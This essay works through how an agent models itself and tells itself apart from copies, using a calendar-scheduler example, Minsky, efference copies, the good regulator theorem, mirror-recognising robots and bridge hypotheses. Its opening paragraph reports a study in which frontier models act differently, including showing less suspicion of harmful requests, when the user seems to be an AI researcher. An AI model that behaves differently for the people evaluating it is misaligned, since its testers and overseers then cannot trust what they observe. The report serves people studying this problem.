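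In larger systems, a model may be able to identify its user. Some software gives the model the user's email address, and a model can recognise certain authors from their style alone. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) found that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can behave differently when the user appears to be a particular AI researcher or to work at certain AI organisations. They can report less confidence about their own behaviour, show less suspicion of potentially harmful requests and reason more often before answering. The effects vary between models and between individuals. A researcher who tests such systems under her own name may therefore not see the behaviour that other users get.

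## Why an agent needs a description of itself

The scheduler makes more changes to Dana's calendar than anyone else does, so a forecast that covers Dana and the booking agent but not the scheduler will miss much of what happens on the calendar. Minsky argued more generally in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that a creature that can answer hypothetical questions about its environment must contain a model of it. He added that, to the extent that the creature's actions affect the environment, the model will need to include "some representation of the creature itself".

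He gave no proof, but a model that leaves out the creature's actions will give wrong answers wherever those actions affect what happens. The qualification "to the extent" is needed because a program that predicts the tides, for example, has no effect on them and can leave itself out of its model.

"Some representation" could mean anything from a list of the edits the scheduler has made today to a working copy of its whole program. How much the scheduler needs depends on the questions it has to answer.

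### Forty cancelled meetings

Suppose Dana cancels 40 meetings over the spring, and the scheduler rebooks 36 of them for later dates, each within a minute of the cancellation. It does this because its developer gave it a background rule that moves a cancelled meeting to the next slot when everyone is free. The other four meetings had no such slot.

Now suppose the scheduler's world model includes Dana, her guests and the booking agent, but not the scheduler itself. In the calendar's history, 36 of 40 cancelled meetings came back, so the model estimates that a cancelled meeting will come back with probability 0.9. That estimate is accurate while the scheduler's rebooking rule is on. Then Dana asks the scheduler to stop rebooking meetings, and it switches the rule off. The model still predicts that nine of the next ten cancelled meetings will come back, but none do. If the model only keeps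 updating its count, its estimate won't fall below one half until Dana has cancelled another 33 meetings.

The model would also have been a poor guide to whether to drop the rule. It predicts that cancelled meetings return nine times out of ten whatever the scheduler does, so dropping the rule seems harmless. If some of those meetings were with important clients, the scheduler would find out too late that nobody else was going to rebook them.

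In the notation for policies and environments, the model has merged two things that the scheduler needs to keep apart:

$$P(\text{back}\mid\text{cancelled})=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\text{cancelled})\,\nu(\text{back}\mid\text{cancelled},a)$$

Here a is either "rebook" or "do nothing", π is the scheduler's own policy and ν is the rest of the world. While the rule was running, the sum was 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. With the rule off, it is 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0. Only π has changed, but a model that stores only the total cannot update π separately. The table compares three models the scheduler could have.

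| What the model includes | Forecast with the rule on | Forecast with the rule off |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the scheduler | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The scheduler's edits, as inputs | 1 if it rebooks, 0 if it doesn't | 1 if it rebooks, 0 if it doesn't |
| Its edits and its rule | 0.9 | 0 |

The scheduler can use the second model to predict what each choice would lead to. To forecast Friday's calendar, it also needs to know which choices it will make, and only the third model contains that information.

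Even the third model's estimate of zero is based on just four cancellations, the only ones the scheduler didn't follow with a rebooking. In all four, there was no free slot. When there was a free slot, a guest might have rebooked the meeting if the scheduler hadn't done so first. With a model that includes the rule, the scheduler can at least tell what it doesn't know, and it could find out by turning the rule off for a few randomly chosen cancellations.

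A scheduler that leaves itself out of its model can also misdescribe other people. Suppose it assumes that Dana made the 36 rebookings. It compares the hypothesis that she wants cancelled meetings back, and so rebooks 90% of them, with the hypothesis that she wants them gone, and rebooks 10%. The evidence favours the first by 9³² to 1 (more than 10³⁰ to 1). The scheduler would be certain that Dana wants her meetings back, based entirely on its own edits. It might then rebook even more often and count those rebookings as further evidence.

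### Subtracting one's own effects

Animals have a similar problem, because their own movements change what they sense. When an animal turns its head, the image of the world sweeps across its eyes just as it would if the world had turned. In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt used the term "reafference" for sensory input that an animal causes by moving, to distinguish it from input with an outside cause.

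In one experiment, von Holst and Mittelstaedt put a fly inside a drum painted with vertical stripes. If the drum turns, the fly turns with it, which in nature would help it to hold its course. When the fly turns of its own accord, the stripes also sweep across its eyes, but no reflex pulls it back. To test whether the fly switches the reflex off whenever it moves, they twisted its head through 180 degrees and fixed it there, which reversed the direction in which the stripes seemed to move. If the fly switched the reflex off, it should still have walked about normally, but it went round and round in circles.

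They proposed that the nervous system keeps a copy of each motor command, now usually called an efference copy, and uses it to cancel the sensation the command should produce. When the fly's head is upside down, the sensation has the opposite sign, so the copy adds to it instead of cancelling it. The fly responds as though the drum were turning, and each correction makes the error worse.

The scheduler can do much the same with its edits. If the calendar shows 52 changes since yesterday and the scheduler's own record accounts for 36 of them, it needs to explain only the remaining 16 by what other people and programs did. Perlis, in *Consciousness as Self-Function* (1997), gives another biological example. A praying mantis has about 100,000 neurons and may eat other mantises, but it doesn't mistakenly attack itself. Perlis counts this as a high degree of self-modelling.

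Neither the mantis nor the fly shows that an agent has to describe its own policy. In the table's terms, the fly's actions are inputs. The fly needs a copy of the command it has just sent and a prediction of how that command will affect its vision, but it doesn't need to know why it turned or whether it will turn again.

### Planning with limited time and memory

At 9:45 Dana asks the scheduler to find a meeting slot for twelve people, and she needs the answer before her ten o'clock call. A full search of everyone's calendars would take 40 minutes, while a quick search would take two and usually find an acceptable slot. To choose between them, the scheduler has to know how fast it is, which it can't learn from the calendars. If it can hold only eight calendars in memory at once, it also has to know that so it can split the job.

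In 1961, Minsky described a planning method that needs this kind of information. A machine sorts problems into types and keeps a table. The entry in row i and column j names a method that usually turns a problem of type i into one of type j. In the scheduler's table, one entry might record that moving the shorter of two clashing meetings usually turns a clash into a meeting without a room, and another that searching the room list usually turns a meeting without a room into a settled one. The machine can find two-step plans like this by multiplying the table by itself, and longer plans by taking higher powers.

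The table's entries describe what the machine's own methods can do, though Minsky didn't present the table as a self-model. The more entries the machine chains into a plan, the less reliable the plan becomes. If each entry's prediction is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, a plan of three steps works 73% of the time and a plan of ten steps only 35%. Minsky thought that even a poor plan would do much better than an exhaustive search.

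In the 1965 paper, Minsky expected any highly intelligent creature to have a model of its own problem-solving, which it would use to divide up its effort. He doubted that the creature could usefully merge this self-model with its model of simple outside objects. He also doubted that anything much simpler than the self-model would help it analyse other creatures of the same kind. For example, the scheduler can use a model of how long its own searches take to estimate when a colleague's scheduler of the same make will reply.

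Deciding how to spend time also takes time. Perlis imagines a robot, Ralph, that has to order a new arm within 24 hours. Ralph mustn't spend so long choosing the best supplier that he misses the deadline, so he needs a process to monitor his reasoning. That process takes time too, and a further process to monitor it would take still more. Perlis concludes that separate modules for each level can't work. Ralph has to treat all of this as one system reasoning about itself, including about the time this reasoning takes. Perlis calls this strong self-reference.

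Ralph's problem seems to have a simpler solution. An engineer could give him an alarm that goes off after 23 hours and makes him order from the best supplier he has found so far. The alarm counts all the time that passes, including the time Ralph spends on each level of reasoning, without having to represent those levels. That removes the regress, although whoever sets the alarm still has to know how long Ralph takes to place an order. Perlis's example gives good reason to include an agent's own speed in its plans, but the case for a special kind of self-reference is weaker. He admits he has no technically precise definition of it and offers his three conditions as very rough guides.

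### Noticing one's own mistakes

Perlis's main argument is that an agent that can notice and correct its own errors needs a concept of itself in its world model, as the place where its beliefs are. Suppose you see that John has grey hair and come to believe that he is old. Later you learn that he is 25 and went grey early. To see that you were mistaken, you have to separate John's age from your belief about it, which had seemed to be the same thing, and recognize that the belief was a fact about you.

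If the scheduler loses its connection to the server, its copy of the calendar may come up blank. A scheduler that can't distinguish "the calendar is empty" from "my copy of the calendar is empty" will then offer Dana's whole week to anyone who asks. If it can represent its copy as separate from the calendar itself, it can check the connection before offering any times.

But an agent can replace a false belief without representing it as a belief. Perlis discusses a study in which children guess what is in a closed candy box. After they say candy, the experimenter shows them that it contains pencils and asks what they had thought was inside before it was opened. Three-year-olds say pencils, while four-year-olds remember that they had said candy. Perlis suggests that the younger children may not remember their first guess, though there are other possible explanations. In any case, they have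 corrected their belief about the box. Similarly, a Bayesian update can lower the scheduler's posterior probability that the booking agent is slow without leaving any record that the scheduler once expected slow exchanges.

A record of the mistake helps when other beliefs came from the same source. Suppose the scheduler schedules a call with a Lisbon client for the wrong hour because it reads times in that client's emails as Madrid time. When Dana corrects the entry, the scheduler could store only the new hour. If it has also recorded how it arrived at the old one, it can check the other six calls it took from the same client's emails. Someone who misjudged John could likewise reconsider other people whose age they had guessed from their hair.

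Perlis goes further and tentatively proposes that consciousness consists of strong self-reference. The argument about errors doesn't depend on this proposal.

### Agents that manage without one

Some agents do well with no self-description. A model-free learner estimates how good each action is in each situation and adjusts the estimate after seeing the result, without predicting what will happen in its environment. Suppose a scheduler of this kind values rebooking a cancelled meeting at 1 and leaving it alone at 0. Dana starts deleting the rebooked meetings. Each deletion counts as a reward of −1 and moves the estimate for rebooking a fifth of the way towards that reward, so it falls from 1 to 0.6, 0.28, 0.02 and then −0.18. After four deletions the scheduler stops rebooking, although it has no representation of the calendar's future or of its own rule.

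Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, trace the case for model-free agents to Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model. They think the success of these agents across many tasks largely supports his view, but they cite growing evidence that the agents learn world models implicitly. In any case, Minsky's argument is about creatures that can answer hypothetical questions, so the model-free scheduler isn't a counterexample. It can't tell Dana what would happen if it stopped rebooking until it has tried stopping.

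AIXI is harder to reconcile with Minsky's argument, because it does answer hypothetical questions about what would happen if it took different actions. It assumes that it will always choose whatever looks best, so it doesn't need to learn its policy. Similarly, a chess program searching ahead can work out its own next move, so it doesn't predict the move from a record of how it usually plays.

This approach works only if all the agent's effects on the world pass through the planner and the planner can work out what it will do later. The rebooking rule breaks the first condition, because it runs in the background and its edits never reach the planner as actions. The second fails whenever the scheduler is too slow to work out every later choice in advance, or when the office is going to install a new version of it next week. The scheduler then has to predict its own later behaviour in some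 other way, as it would predict the booking agent's.

### The good regulator theorem

Anyone looking for a proof that agents need models will soon find *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), but it proves something much narrower than its title suggests. A regulator is anything that acts to hold an outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does. If the title were true in its ordinary sense, a regulator of itself would seem to need a model of itself.

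Suppose Dana's morning meeting either ends on time or overruns, with equal probability, and the scheduler either keeps the next meeting where it is or pushes it back. The day runs smoothly if the scheduler keeps the next meeting after a punctual one and pushes it back after an overrun. Otherwise the day is a muddle. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as it becomes less predictable:

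$$H(Z)=-\sum_k p(z_k)\log p(z_k)$$

If the scheduler always chooses correctly, every day is smooth and the entropy is zero. If it tosses a coin after an overrun, the day is smooth three-quarters of the time and the entropy is 0.81 bits.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same situation, and that these lead to different outcomes. It could then lower the entropy by shifting some probability from one action to the other to make the outcomes more unequal in frequency, so it was not optimal after all. All the actions that an optimal regulator might take in a given situation must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it loses nothing by always taking one of them. Its action is then a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's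 states "seen through a mapping".

The mapping can be very crude. Richens and colleagues point out that it may be a constant function, which gives the same action in every state. The measure of success is also odd, since it rewards constancy whether or not the outcome is good. A scheduler that always made the wrong choice and produced a muddle every day would also have zero entropy.

The theorem also doesn't cover every good regulator, as Conant and Ashby acknowledge. If the scheduler chooses at random between pushing the next meeting back by 30 minutes and by 35, and both work equally well, it is optimal even though its action isn't a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby regard such a regulator as unnecessarily complex.

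The theorem also doesn't address self-description, because the regulator models the system it acts on. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The regulator consists of the variables in the hunter's brain, and the system includes the bird and the gun but not the brain. The hunter's posture counts as one of the disturbances. So the modelled system can include an agent's body, but it doesn't include the part that chooses the actions.

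Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a replacement theorem that covers every good regulator. They treat the agent and its environment as two deterministic machines that affect each other step by step. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting points, the pair stays within a set of good states forever. An observer can then interpret each of the agent's internal states as a belief that the environment is in one of certain states. These beliefs change as they should when the agent acts and receives new input, and they always imply that the agent's goal is being met.

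The theorem needs an observer to attribute beliefs to the regulator, as Minsky's definition of a model does, and these beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop is a good regulator, but it has only one internal state, so the observer can only attribute to it a belief that never changes. The theorem applies equally to the doorstop and to a detective, which Virgo and colleagues offer as a contrasting example because a detective's beliefs narrow with each clue.

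The theorem also applies to systems that regulate themselves, such as an animal that keeps its body temperature steady. Suppose a scheduler's only goal is to keep its own queue of requests below 100. By the theorem, an observer can credit the scheduler with beliefs about its environment, including the people who send the requests. The theorem doesn't justify crediting it with a model of itself, even though it regulates itself.

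### What general agents must have learned

Richens and colleagues use a much more demanding idea of a model. For them, a world model is an estimate of the probability P that an action a in state s leads to state s′. They consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each made up of as many as n sub-goals to reach in order, or a choice between such sequences. Its failure rate δ says how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, for example, it has at least 90% of the best agent's chance of success on every goal. They prove that anyone who knows how such an agent would act on each goal can work out an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most:

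$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

A researcher can infer what an agent has learned about another agent by offering it bets. Suppose the booking agent exchanges a ticket within the hour with probability 0.9. The researcher asks the scheduler to move a meeting 40 times and lets it choose between two goals, that at most r of the exchanges are quick or that more than r are. When r is small, the second goal is the better bet. As r rises, a perfect scheduler switches to the first goal when r reaches 36, the median number of quick exchanges, and from this the researcher infers that the probability is about 0.9. A scheduler with no information about the booking agent wouldn't know when to switch.

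The bound gets tighter as the goals get longer. For a probability of 0.9, the error is at most 0.07 for a perfect agent with goals of up to 40 sub-goals, and at most 0.03 for an agent only half as successful as the best possible one but with goals of up to 400 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent concerned only with the next state need not reveal anything about these probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which action is best, and many different sets of probabilities would make the same action best.

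The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, with probabilities that never change and with every state reachable from every other. Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely on some goals, which makes the theorem's guarantee useless for them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

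This world model may have to include part of the agent. If the state of a delivery robot's environment includes the robot's position and battery charge, the robot must have learned how its actions change both. But the action is an input to the model, as it is for AIXI and for the fly, so the theorem doesn't require the agent to have learned how likely it is to take any particular action.

The forty meetings show how much the two can differ. If the rebooking rule runs in the background, it is part of the planner's environment, and a cancelled meeting comes back with probability 0.9 when the planner does nothing. A scheduler that satisfied the theorem would have learned this probability. The theorem no longer applies once Dana has the rule switched off, because the probabilities have changed and one of the theorem's assumptions no longer holds.

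A different result comes closer to supporting Minsky's argument. Richens and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Richens and Everitt that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, a representation of what causes what. They point out that this takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment. If the changes include somebody switching off the scheduler's own background rule, a scheduler that can adapt to this would presumably have to represent the rule as the cause of the rebookings. This extends their result to a case they don't discuss.

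### When the need is real

Minsky's claim is therefore easiest to defend in its weakest form. An agent that predicts the effects of its actions has to represent those actions, but many agents need only treat them as inputs to the prediction. This is enough for a chess program without a clock, while one that plays against a clock must also represent how deep it can search in the time left.

An agent needs a description of its own policy when it has to predict behaviour of its own that its planner doesn't choose or can't work out in advance, such as the effects of background rules and habits, or what a later version of the agent will do. The need is greatest when that behaviour may change, because a model that treats it as part of the environment will work until the change and then fail without warning. If the behaviour never changes, the agent loses little by modelling it this way, though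 it may attribute its own actions to other people.

The scheduler needs such a description, but it can be short. One line recording that a rule rebooks cancelled meetings would have been enough to correct the forecast. The scheduler would also have to identify the rule as its own and not, say, as part of the identical program that works for Dana's colleague.

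## How an agent finds out which description is its own

Suppose the office keeps a register of everything that can edit its calendars. The register lists two schedulers of the same make, client 14 and client 15, with the source code, permissions and past edits of each. Client 14 may delete meetings, while client 15 may only move them. Dana's scheduler copies the register into its world model. It now has an accurate description of itself, but it can't predict whether its next deletion will go through, because it doesn't know which client it is.

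### Knowing everything except which one is oneself

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes how he once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with every lap, and eventually he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart. He had correctly believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

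Perry argued that no other phrase can replace "I" in this explanation. Suppose he had come to believe that John Perry was making a mess. To explain why he stopped, we would have to add that he believed "I am John Perry", which uses "I" again. A longer description, such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi", has the same problem, and it might not even fit him, since he could have shaved and forgotten. Perry calls beliefs about who, where and when one is "locating beliefs". For example, two lost campers can accept every sentence in the same guidebook and still disagree about where they are.

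Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, gave an extreme case of the problem, in which two gods know every proposition that is true of their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which one he is. Lewis concluded that a god who learned where he lived would be ascribing a property to himself rather than learning another proposition.

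In terms of probability, the scheduler needs hypotheses about pairs (w, i), where w is a complete description of the world and i is one of the things in it. For any w that contains both clients:

$$P(w)=P(w,14)+P(w,15)$$

Self-location is the problem of dividing P(w) between the two clients, and the register can raise P(w) almost to one without changing how it is divided.

A god could find out which god he is by looking at what he is throwing. A complete list of propositions already includes the fact that one god sees manna and the other sees thunderbolts, so he learns something new only because he can connect one of those facts with what he himself is seeing.

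Some philosophers doubt that self-location is a special problem. They treat it as a case of Frege's puzzle about belief, in which a stargazer can believe that the Morning Star is bright and the Evening Star is not, because she doesn't realise that both are Venus. In their view, Perry similarly failed to notice that two ways of thinking picked out one man. Torre and Weber (2019) reply in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles* that objective information alone can't resolve puzzles about the self. An astronomer can help the stargazer by telling her that the two stars are one planet, but more facts about clients 14 and 15 won't help the scheduler in the same way.

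A developer could put "You are client 14" in the scheduler's settings. This is often sensible, provided the program takes "you" to mean whatever carries out its commands. But if someone copies the settings file to the other scheduler and forgets to change the line, both will identify themselves as client 14. It is safer if the scheduler can check the label itself.

### Matching commands to what happens

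The scheduler can check by acting. Suppose it finds a stream of edits in the log under "client 14". The edits could come from the scheduler itself, another agent or a timer. Each minute for five minutes, the scheduler tosses a coin, editing a test entry on heads and doing nothing on tails. It then checks whether client 14 edited that entry in the same minutes and left it alone in the others.

The log sometimes loses an entry, so if client 14 is the scheduler, the two match with probability 0.9. Another agent or a timer would match only by luck, with probability 0.5. Suppose all five minutes match and the three explanations were equally likely beforehand. Then:

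$$P(\text{self}\mid 5\text{ matches})=\frac{0.9^5}{0.9^5+0.5^5+0.5^5}=\frac{0.590}{0.653}\approx 0.90$$

A sixth match would raise this to 0.94, while a mismatch in the sixth minute would lower it to 0.65. The coin matters because it makes the scheduler's edits hard for anyone else to predict. If the scheduler edited on the hour, a timer might match its edits perfectly.

*A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"* (Gold and Scassellati, 2007) describes Nico, an upper-body humanoid robot that makes this kind of comparison. For each object in view, Nico compares three explanations of the object's movement, using only whether its own motors are running and whether the object is moving.

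Under the "self" explanation, the motors cause the movement. This explanation has two parameters, the probability that the object moves when the motors are running and the probability that it moves when they aren't. To get the likelihood of the whole sequence, Nico multiplies the probabilities for each moment:

$$\lambda_{\text{self}}=\prod_t P(M_t\mid\Phi_t)$$

Here Φₜ indicates whether the motors are running at time t, and Mₜ indicates whether the object is moving. Like the fly with its efference copy, Nico treats its own actions as inputs and doesn't need to predict them.

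In the "inanimate" model, the object moves at random with a fixed probability, whatever Nico's motors are doing. The "animate other" model is a copy of the self model, except that Nico can't observe the other agent's motors and has to infer from the movement whether they are running. Copying the self model meant that Gold and Scassellati didn't have to train a separate model of people. They assumed that people, like Nico, tend to keep moving once they have started.

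Nico began with all of its movement probabilities set to 0.5, so they did not initially link its motors to movement. For four minutes it swept its arm to a random position about every five seconds and watched. There was no mirror, and nobody told it which object was the arm. Light fixtures and students in the hallway were distractions. Nico counted how often each object moved with the motors on and off. An object's movements counted more toward the self model when the object seemed likely to be part of Nico.

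By the end, the probability of movement was about 0.73 with the motors running and 0.11 with them at rest, while the probability of random movement was 0.02. Nico made about nine observations a second, so with these values it could quickly rule out an explanation. Suppose an object moves for ten observations in a row while Nico's motors are at rest. The probability of this is 0.11¹⁰, less than one in a billion, if the object is Nico itself, and 0.73¹⁰, or about 4%, if it is another agent that was active the whole time.

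Gold and Scassellati then stopped the learning and tested Nico with a mirror. They also had it watch Gold for two minutes as he sat nearly still, drank water and juggled. In all 20 repetitions, Nico classified its reflection as "self" and Gold as "animate other". It needed only one complete arm movement to recognise the reflection. Stoytchev (2011) reports in *Self-detection in robots* that a 2009 version of the method also worked when a person tried to copy the robot. Copying is difficult because a person can only start after seeing the robot move.

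The experiment shows that an agent can recognise its reflection without any idea of how it looks to others, although some psychologists had thought such an idea was necessary. The task was less demanding than the usual mirror test for animals, in which researchers mark the animal's face and see whether it uses the mirror to reach for the mark. Nico never learned what it looked like or where the reflected arm was in relation to the real one, but Gold and Scassellati expected both to be fairly easy to add. They also noted that four minutes of learning is a poor match for human development, since children take about two years to recognise themselves in a mirror.

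Nico also puts its arm and the reflection in the same category. In effect, it counts anything that moves when its motors run as "self". The scheduler would make a similar mistake with Dana's phone, which displays every edit as soon as the scheduler makes it. To tell the phone from the program that makes the edits, the scheduler needs to know that edits travel from the program to the phone.

The method can also miss parts of the agent. The background rule that rebooked Dana's cancelled meetings acted without a command from the planner. If the planner looked for edits that matched its commands, it would attribute the rule's edits to another agent. To identify the rule as its own, it would need different evidence, such as the rebookings stopping whenever the scheduler is offline.

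### Mimics, delays and copies

Stoytchev's robot used timing in more detail. It was an arm with six coloured markers, and it made 500 random movements over about 45 minutes to learn the usual delay between a command and the movement that followed. This came to about 1.03 seconds. In later tests, the robot counted a movement as a response to its last command if the delay was within 25% of this figure, or between about 0.78 and 1.29 seconds. It kept two scores for each marker:

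$$N=\frac{\text{responses}}{\text{commands}},\qquad S=\frac{\text{responses}}{\text{all movements of the marker}}$$

The robot classified a marker as part of itself only if both scores were above 0.75. Using both helps rule out coincidences. A constantly flickering light might seem to respond to every command, giving a high N, but most of its flickers would be unrelated to the commands, so S would be low. A cup that the arm occasionally knocks would have a high S and a low N.

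At first, the scores excluded part of the robot's own body. The arm had three joints, which it could move in seven combinations. The shoulder markers moved in only four of them, so their N could not get much above 4/7, or about 0.57. Stoytchev fixed this by calculating N separately for each combination and requiring a high score for at least one.

He then used video editing to add a second arm to the scene. When the two arms moved independently, the robot classified all twelve markers correctly. S was at least 0.90 for its own markers and at most 0.12 for the others. When the second arm copied the first with a delay of 0.66 seconds, the result depended on when the copying began. If the robot already knew its own delay by then, it easily rejected the second arm, which almost always moved too late.

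A robot that was still learning its delay had more trouble. It detected one cluster of movements about a second after its commands and another at about 1.7 seconds, and calculated an average of 1.36 seconds. With a tolerance of 25%, it would accept any delay between 1.02 and 1.70 seconds, which would just include typical movements of both arms. Stoytchev didn't regard this as a serious weakness, because people and animals never meet a mimic that copies them continuously for long periods. But software can, since a backup server may repeat every edit on the main server a few seconds later, from the day the scheduler is installed.

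Long delays cause a different error. Stoytchev's method times each movement from the most recent command, and the arm received a new command about every five seconds. If the true delay were six seconds, each movement would come about one second after the next command. The robot might still recognise its arm, but it would associate each movement with the wrong command.

The scheduler would face this problem if the log updated only overnight, after hundreds of commands. It could then match content instead of timing, by writing a random 20-digit number in the notes of a test entry and looking for that number the next morning. Gold and Scassellati's equation can be extended in this way, since M and Φ could be detailed descriptions of a movement and a command. But matching content won't detect a mimic that copies everything, including the number.

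*Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) points out that two robots of the same kind will have very similar delays, so a delay can't uniquely identify a robot. But the robots can still tell themselves apart if they move at different times. Researchers have put three identical-looking robots in front of a mirror and had them all move at random. Each recognised itself, because only its own reflection followed its commands.

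Exact copies can't use this solution. Suppose clients 14 and 15 run the same code with the same memory, receive the same inputs and use the same sequence of random numbers. Their coin flips always agree, so both streams of edits match the scheduler's commands equally well. Every observation multiplies the probabilities of "I am client 14" and "I am client 15" by the same number, so if both probabilities start at one half, they stay at one half.

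The copies are indistinguishable only while their inputs are the same. If both try to delete a meeting and only client 14 has permission, client 14 will see the meeting disappear and the other will see an error message, so each will know which client it is. Until then, a scheduler can still predict what both will do. How it should choose when a copy is making the same choice is a question about agents that model one another.

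### A pattern that could replace the mind

Ben Goertzel, an artificial intelligence researcher, proposed a criterion for the self that doesn't depend on matching commands. In his account, a self is a pattern that a mind recognises in the world and that, by the mind's own reasoning, could replace the mind without changing much. The pattern is smaller than the mind, so it will leave things out, but they should make little difference.

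The scheduler could apply the replacement test to last spring's calendar. If a program that behaved like the booking agent had taken its place, the calendar would have been almost entirely different. A program that matched the planner's choices but lacked the background rule would have missed 36 rebookings. Adding the rule to the description removes that difference. So the rule is part of the scheduler under the replacement test but not under the matching test.

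But an agent can't use this test alone to find out which description is its own, because a description of the colleague's scheduler might pass equally well. Two programs of the same make can replace each other with few changes, and the agent would still not know whether it had permission to delete a meeting. The test identifies what kind of thing the agent is, but the agent needs something like the coin test to find out which one of that kind it is.

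The phrase "according to the mind's own reasoning" in Goertzel's definition creates another difficulty. If the scheduler wrongly believes that it never edits at night, a description without night-time edits will seem to it to be a perfect replacement. The scheduler could discover its mistake by comparing the description with the log, but the definition doesn't require this.

Goertzel also claimed that a mind can learn a self vastly more easily in a society of similar minds. *From Complexity to Creativity* (Goertzel, 1997) describes how a child might do this. An infant first learns through touch to distinguish her body from everything else. She then learns about people by watching them, infers that she is a person, and applies what she has learned to herself. She also guesses what others think of her and adds this to her picture of herself.

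This reverses the order Gold and Scassellati used, since Nico learned about itself first and then used a copy of that model for other people. Either order can save effort if the agents are alike. If the colleague's scheduler fails whenever it loads nine calendars, Dana's scheduler can learn its own probable limit without having to fail. But if the other program runs on an older server, the inference may be wrong. Goertzel's claim is plausible for agents that have similar companions, but he supports it with an account of human development rather than an experiment comparing minds raised with and without company.

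### Connecting inputs and outputs to physical events

Nico's programmers had told it which signals came from its motors and which from its camera. A more general agent might describe the world in terms of servers, memory and network traffic, and would then have to work out which events in that description were its own inputs and outputs. In a 2013 essay, *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Rob Bensinger used the term "bridge hypothesis" for a hypothesis about which events these are.

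The scheduler's hypothesis about the world might be that process 14 on the office server sends requests to the calendar database. A bridge hypothesis might add: "When I decide to move a meeting, process 14 sends a request, and when I see a free slot, this part of process 14's memory contains a zero." The scheduler needs both to predict what it will see, because the first describes what happens on the server but doesn't connect it with anything the scheduler observes.

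One natural approach is to extend AIXI's preference for short programs. If ℓ(w) is the length in bits of a world description and ℓ(b) is the length of a bridge, the pair gets the weight:

$$2^{-(\ell(w)+\ell(b))}$$

Suppose "I am process 14" takes 10 bits, while "I am process 14 until midnight and process 15 afterwards" takes 25. The longer bridge then starts with 1/32,768 of the shorter one's weight. If the office did move the scheduler to process 15 at midnight, the coin test would now give matches for process 15. At the same match probabilities as before, each match favours the longer bridge by 0.9 to 0.5, so 18 in a row would overcome its initial disadvantage.

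An agent that can change its bridge hypothesis can account for changes to its hardware. It can predict that its inputs will stop during a server restart, or that its decisions will have different effects after someone replaces a network card. If its designers fix the bridge hypothesis in advance, the agent may keep identifying itself with a machine it no longer runs on. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein listed realistic world-models as an open problem in their research agenda for aligning AI, because the standard theory of induction places the agent outside the environment it is learning about.

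A bridge can also fit the evidence only because the evidence was written into it. For example, a table could link the temperature of the office kettle at each minute to whatever the scheduler observed at that minute, and so fit everything the scheduler has ever observed. The preference for simplicity counts against such a bridge because the table has to grow with every observation. A table for a thousand yes-or-no observations would take about a thousand bits, so the bridge's weight would be tiny.

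But weighting descriptions by simplicity has drawbacks too. If a million identical processes are running, picking out a typical one by number takes about 20 bits, but "the first process" takes far fewer. The weighting therefore makes an agent more confident that it is the first process, only because that process is easier to describe.

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, published in 2021, was a later attempt to do without a separate bridge. In her theory, the agent knows its own source code, and each of its hypotheses covers both the physical world and the outputs of programs. Roughly, a program is running in a world if the physical state of that world would have been detectably different had the program's output been different. The theory is "infra-Bayesian" because a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent prepares for the worst distribution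 in the set, which lets it use a hypothesis that describes only some features of a world too complex to model in full.

Suppose the scheduler doesn't yet know whether its program will output "move" or "wait". Under one hypothesis, client 14 will edit the Leeds meeting if the output is "move" and do nothing if it is "wait", while client 15 will edit it either way. Only client 14's behaviour then depends on the scheduler's program. If both clients run the program on the same input, both depend on its output. Kosoy's agent doesn't have to decide which client it is, because its goals refer to which programs are running and what they output, not to a particular location.

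This approach handles exact copies well, but in Kosoy's original version the agent's goals have to satisfy a monotonicity condition, which means that running an additional computation can never make things worse by the agent's standards. Anyone who thinks some computations could involve suffering will find that hard to accept. The theory also describes an idealised agent with knowledge that many practical systems lack. For example, a large language model can't recite the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour.

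### What a language model's self could be

With a language model, it is unclear what the self-description should be about. Suppose both schedulers in the office are built on the same model. At least three things could count as the "self" of Dana's scheduler:

| Candidate | What it is | What the two schedulers have in common |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The numbers the model learned in training | All of them |
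| The running instance | One computation, with a particular conversation in its memory | Only the weights it uses and any shared text |
| The character | The assistant that the text portrays, with a name, manner and values | As much as their training and instructions give them |

Each candidate is useful for different questions. If Dana asks whether a new session would give her the same answer, the scheduler needs to know about the weights. If she asks whether it remembers what she said this morning, it needs to know about the running instance. If she asks whether it would ever read her private notes, a description of the character may be the most useful, as long as the character reliably controls what the system does.

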